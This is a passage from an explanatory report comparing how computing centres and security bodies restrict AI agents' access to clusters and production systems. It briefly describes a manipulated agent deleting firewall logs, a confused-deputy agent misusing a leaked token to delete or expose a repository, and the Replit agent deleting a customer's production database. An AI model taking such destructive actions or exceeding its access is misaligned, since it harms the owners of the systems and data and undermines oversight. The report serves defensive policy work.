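LUMI's rules make the same distinction for indirect access. A user may connect an agent on their own workstation to a tool server on LUMI, but not an agent hosted by another company, because the hosted agent could then run commands on LUMI without having the key.

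The rule keeps the key on a machine the user controls, but most agent programs still send file contents and command output from the cluster to a model in the provider's cloud at each step. LUMI addresses this separately by telling users never to process confidential data with AI agents.

Fred Hutch, a cancer research centre in Seattle, is stricter about data. It forbids any AI tool on its cluster that sends prompts, data or usage information to an outside server. It specifically bans AI editor extensions, such as GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code for VS Code, when a researcher connects the editor to the cluster over Remote-SSH. The editor's window is on the researcher's laptop, but part of the extension runs on the cluster and may open connections to an AI company from there.

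Researchers can still use models that run entirely on the cluster without outside connections, and they can run AI-written code after reviewing it thoroughly. Fred Hutch says AI tools should write workflow scripts instead of submitting or managing jobs directly. A person can then review the script before it uses shared resources, and other researchers can repeat the work.

### The seven centres compared

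| Centre | Unattended use | Permitted machines | Credentials | Enforcement | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT CSAIL | No general ban, but a person opens the connection | Laptops, workstations, group servers and assigned compute nodes | The agent reuses the user's login | DUO, sshguard and a script on one login machine | Lockouts and load on shared systems |
| University of Arizona | Banned | Compute nodes for heavy work | No secrets in prompts | Staff can stop agents and restrict accounts | Unpredictable actions that are hard to reconstruct |
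| NERSC | Without prompts only in an isolated environment | Login nodes for small programs | The agent has the user's permissions; no secrets in prompts | Mostly settings that the user chooses | Human control and protection of shared data |
| USC CARC | Prompts can't be skipped in the supported programs | Login nodes for light work, compute nodes for the rest | The agent can't read private SSH keys | Installed settings and a hook | One wrong command can affect many users |
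| Purdue RCAC | The agent must ask before destructive actions | Login nodes for light work, Slurm for the rest | No secrets in the agent's context | Published settings; staff can stop agents | Agents act faster than users can read |
| LUMI | Discouraged for long sessions | LUMI or the user's own workstation | None for agents hosted elsewhere | Terms of use; staff can stop disruptive processes | Security and stability |
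| Fred Hutch | AI tools should not submit jobs | The cluster only for tools with no outside connection | No specific rule | No technical control described | Security, compliance and intellectual property |

Arizona, NERSC, Purdue and LUMI all state that users are responsible for what their agents do. This gives users a reason to be careful, but it doesn't undo the damage if an agent deletes another group's files.

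### Should a centre ban unattended agents?

The best argument for a ban is that other people share the risk. An agent left running overnight may finish one researcher's analysis, but if it goes wrong, it may make the login node unusable for hundreds of others. A ban is also simple to explain, and staff don't have to check whether each user has configured a sandbox correctly. The University of Arizona adds that staff may be unable to work out afterwards what an agent did, which makes it harder to prevent the next accident.

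However, the ban removes much of the benefit of an agent. A researcher who wants to test 200 versions of a program overnight would have to stay up to approve each one, and would probably stop reading the prompts long before the end. Claude Code users accept more than 90% of permission prompts, and NERSC warns that too many routine requests make approval meaningless. Individual approval can satisfy Arizona's rule without providing much oversight.

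A ban is also hard to enforce. The agent works under the user's account, and Wharton concludes that no detection method is completely reliable. Arizona's staff may stop any activity that looks like an unsupervised agent, even before they know what the user intended. An ordinary script that resubmits failed jobs could look the same, so staff will sometimes stop legitimate work.

Purdue RCAC points out that its researchers already use these tools. If a centre bans them, some researchers may keep using them in secret, without the settings that make the agents safer. Neither Purdue nor Arizona has published accident figures, so nobody can yet compare the results of the two policies.

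A narrower ban seems better for most clusters. Arizona separately forbids agents from deleting files, changing permissions or submitting large numbers of jobs without supervision. A centre could keep that rule and permit unattended work inside a container that has limited computing time and cannot change shared data.

Repairing a production server means changing the live system, so a container can't make the repair harmless. A company has good reason to ban unattended changes there, except for small, tested operations such as restarting one service. Reading logs unattended is much less dangerous, provided the logs contain no secrets or personal data.

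### The six agencies' advice

In May 2026, CISA (2026) announced guidance on AI agents that it had written with the Australian Cyber Security Centre and four other agencies. The agencies say organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

Taken literally, this would keep agents away from most production systems. But the same guidance explains how to control agents that perform high-impact actions, so the agencies evidently expect some organisations to go beyond this limit. They recommend starting with low-risk tasks and expanding an agent's access in stages, with a way to withdraw it after a failure.

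For privileged actions, their main recommendations are:

- Give the agent a credential only when it needs one, and require fresh cryptographic proof of its identity before every privileged request.
- Check each request against a central policy, because a permission granted when the agent started may no longer be appropriate.
- Require a person's approval for actions such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, not the agent.
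- Prevent agents from changing their own privileges or writing to their logs.

CSAIL's reused connection wouldn't meet the first recommendation, because the agent can send many commands after the person proves their identity once. A company could combine the two approaches by letting an agent read logs over an open connection but requiring a new certificate for each restart.

The guidance illustrates the danger of broad rights with an agent that installs software updates and can write almost anywhere on a company's devices. A malicious employee asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the employee isn't part of the IT group allowed to delete logs. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. A narrower credential would also help, since an agent that installs patches rarely needs to delete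 firewall logs.

The document is advice, and according to its disclaimer, the material is general and readers should seek professional advice for their own circumstances. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the cyber security centre's parent agency, urged organisations to review the document and recommended having a way to interrupt or stop an agent.

### NIST's unfinished overlays

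SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security controls. An overlay is a set of these controls chosen and adapted for a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. NIST gave the project its current name on 20 October 2026, after an executive order introduced the government's new term for AI.

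NIST's agent overlays aren't ready to use. The project page has only an annotated outline for predictive AI, which NIST released for discussion in January 2026. NIST had aimed to publish a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. Its work on agent identity is a separate project.

The overlays will be optional when they appear. NIST says organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as suit them. In the meantime, a company can choose controls from the existing catalogue, but it has to decide for itself how they apply to an agent.

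### OWASP's list for agentic applications

In December 2025, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announced the 2026 edition of OWASP's list of the ten main risks in agentic applications. Hundreds of people contributed, and the expert reviewers included staff from NIST, Microsoft and AWS. Sotiropoulos and colleagues link many of the risks to real incidents or demonstrated attacks, but the list doesn't measure how often each one occurs.

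The third entry, identity and privilege abuse, is the most relevant to production access. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has a powerful GitHub token and accidentally passes it on when handing a task to a less privileged agent. An attacker then sends a request to the second agent, which acts as a confused deputy and uses the token to delete a private repository or make it public.

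Descope, which sells identity software, quotes the list's remedy as "Issue short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens per task", together with a separate identity for each agent. In the example, the first agent's token would cover only that agent's task, so the second agent couldn't use it to delete the repository.

The tenth entry covers rogue agents, and Sotiropoulos uses the Replit deletion to illustrate it. The deleted production database belonged to a Replit customer, Jason Lemkin, not to Replit as his slides say. An over-eager or mistaken agent could have caused the same damage, so a company should limit what an agent can delete before it knows whether the agent is "rogue".

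### What is binding

The OWASP list, the joint guidance and the NIST overlays are all voluntary, but a computing centre can enforce its rules by closing accounts.

| Document | Who has to follow it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| University of Arizona's policy | Users of its clusters | Supervision of agents, destructive actions and credentials |
| LUMI's terms of use | Users of LUMI | Credential sharing, including with agents hosted elsewhere |
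| Wharton's proposed wording | Nobody unless the university adopts it | Agents' use of a person's login session |
| Joint guidance from six agencies | Nobody | Security of agents throughout their use |
| NIST's agent overlays | Nobody; not yet published | Controls for single agents and groups of agents |
| OWASP's list | Nobody | Ten risks and their remedies |
| CISA's Directive 26-04 | US federal civilian agencies | Security updates, not agents' access |

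The directive in the last row is a binding government rule, unlike guidance. In June 2026, CISA (2026) required federal agencies to fix their most dangerous software vulnerabilities first. According to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the directive applies to civilian agencies in the executive branch. It doesn't bind their contractors directly, but the agencies must review the contracts of contractors that support or operate their systems.

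A company can make advice binding by writing it into its employment rules and supplier contracts. For example, a contract could require a supplier to use a separate identity for each agent and to get a named employee's approval before deleting production data. The company should also restrict the supplier's credentials, because a contract lets it claim damages after a deletion but doesn't prevent one.
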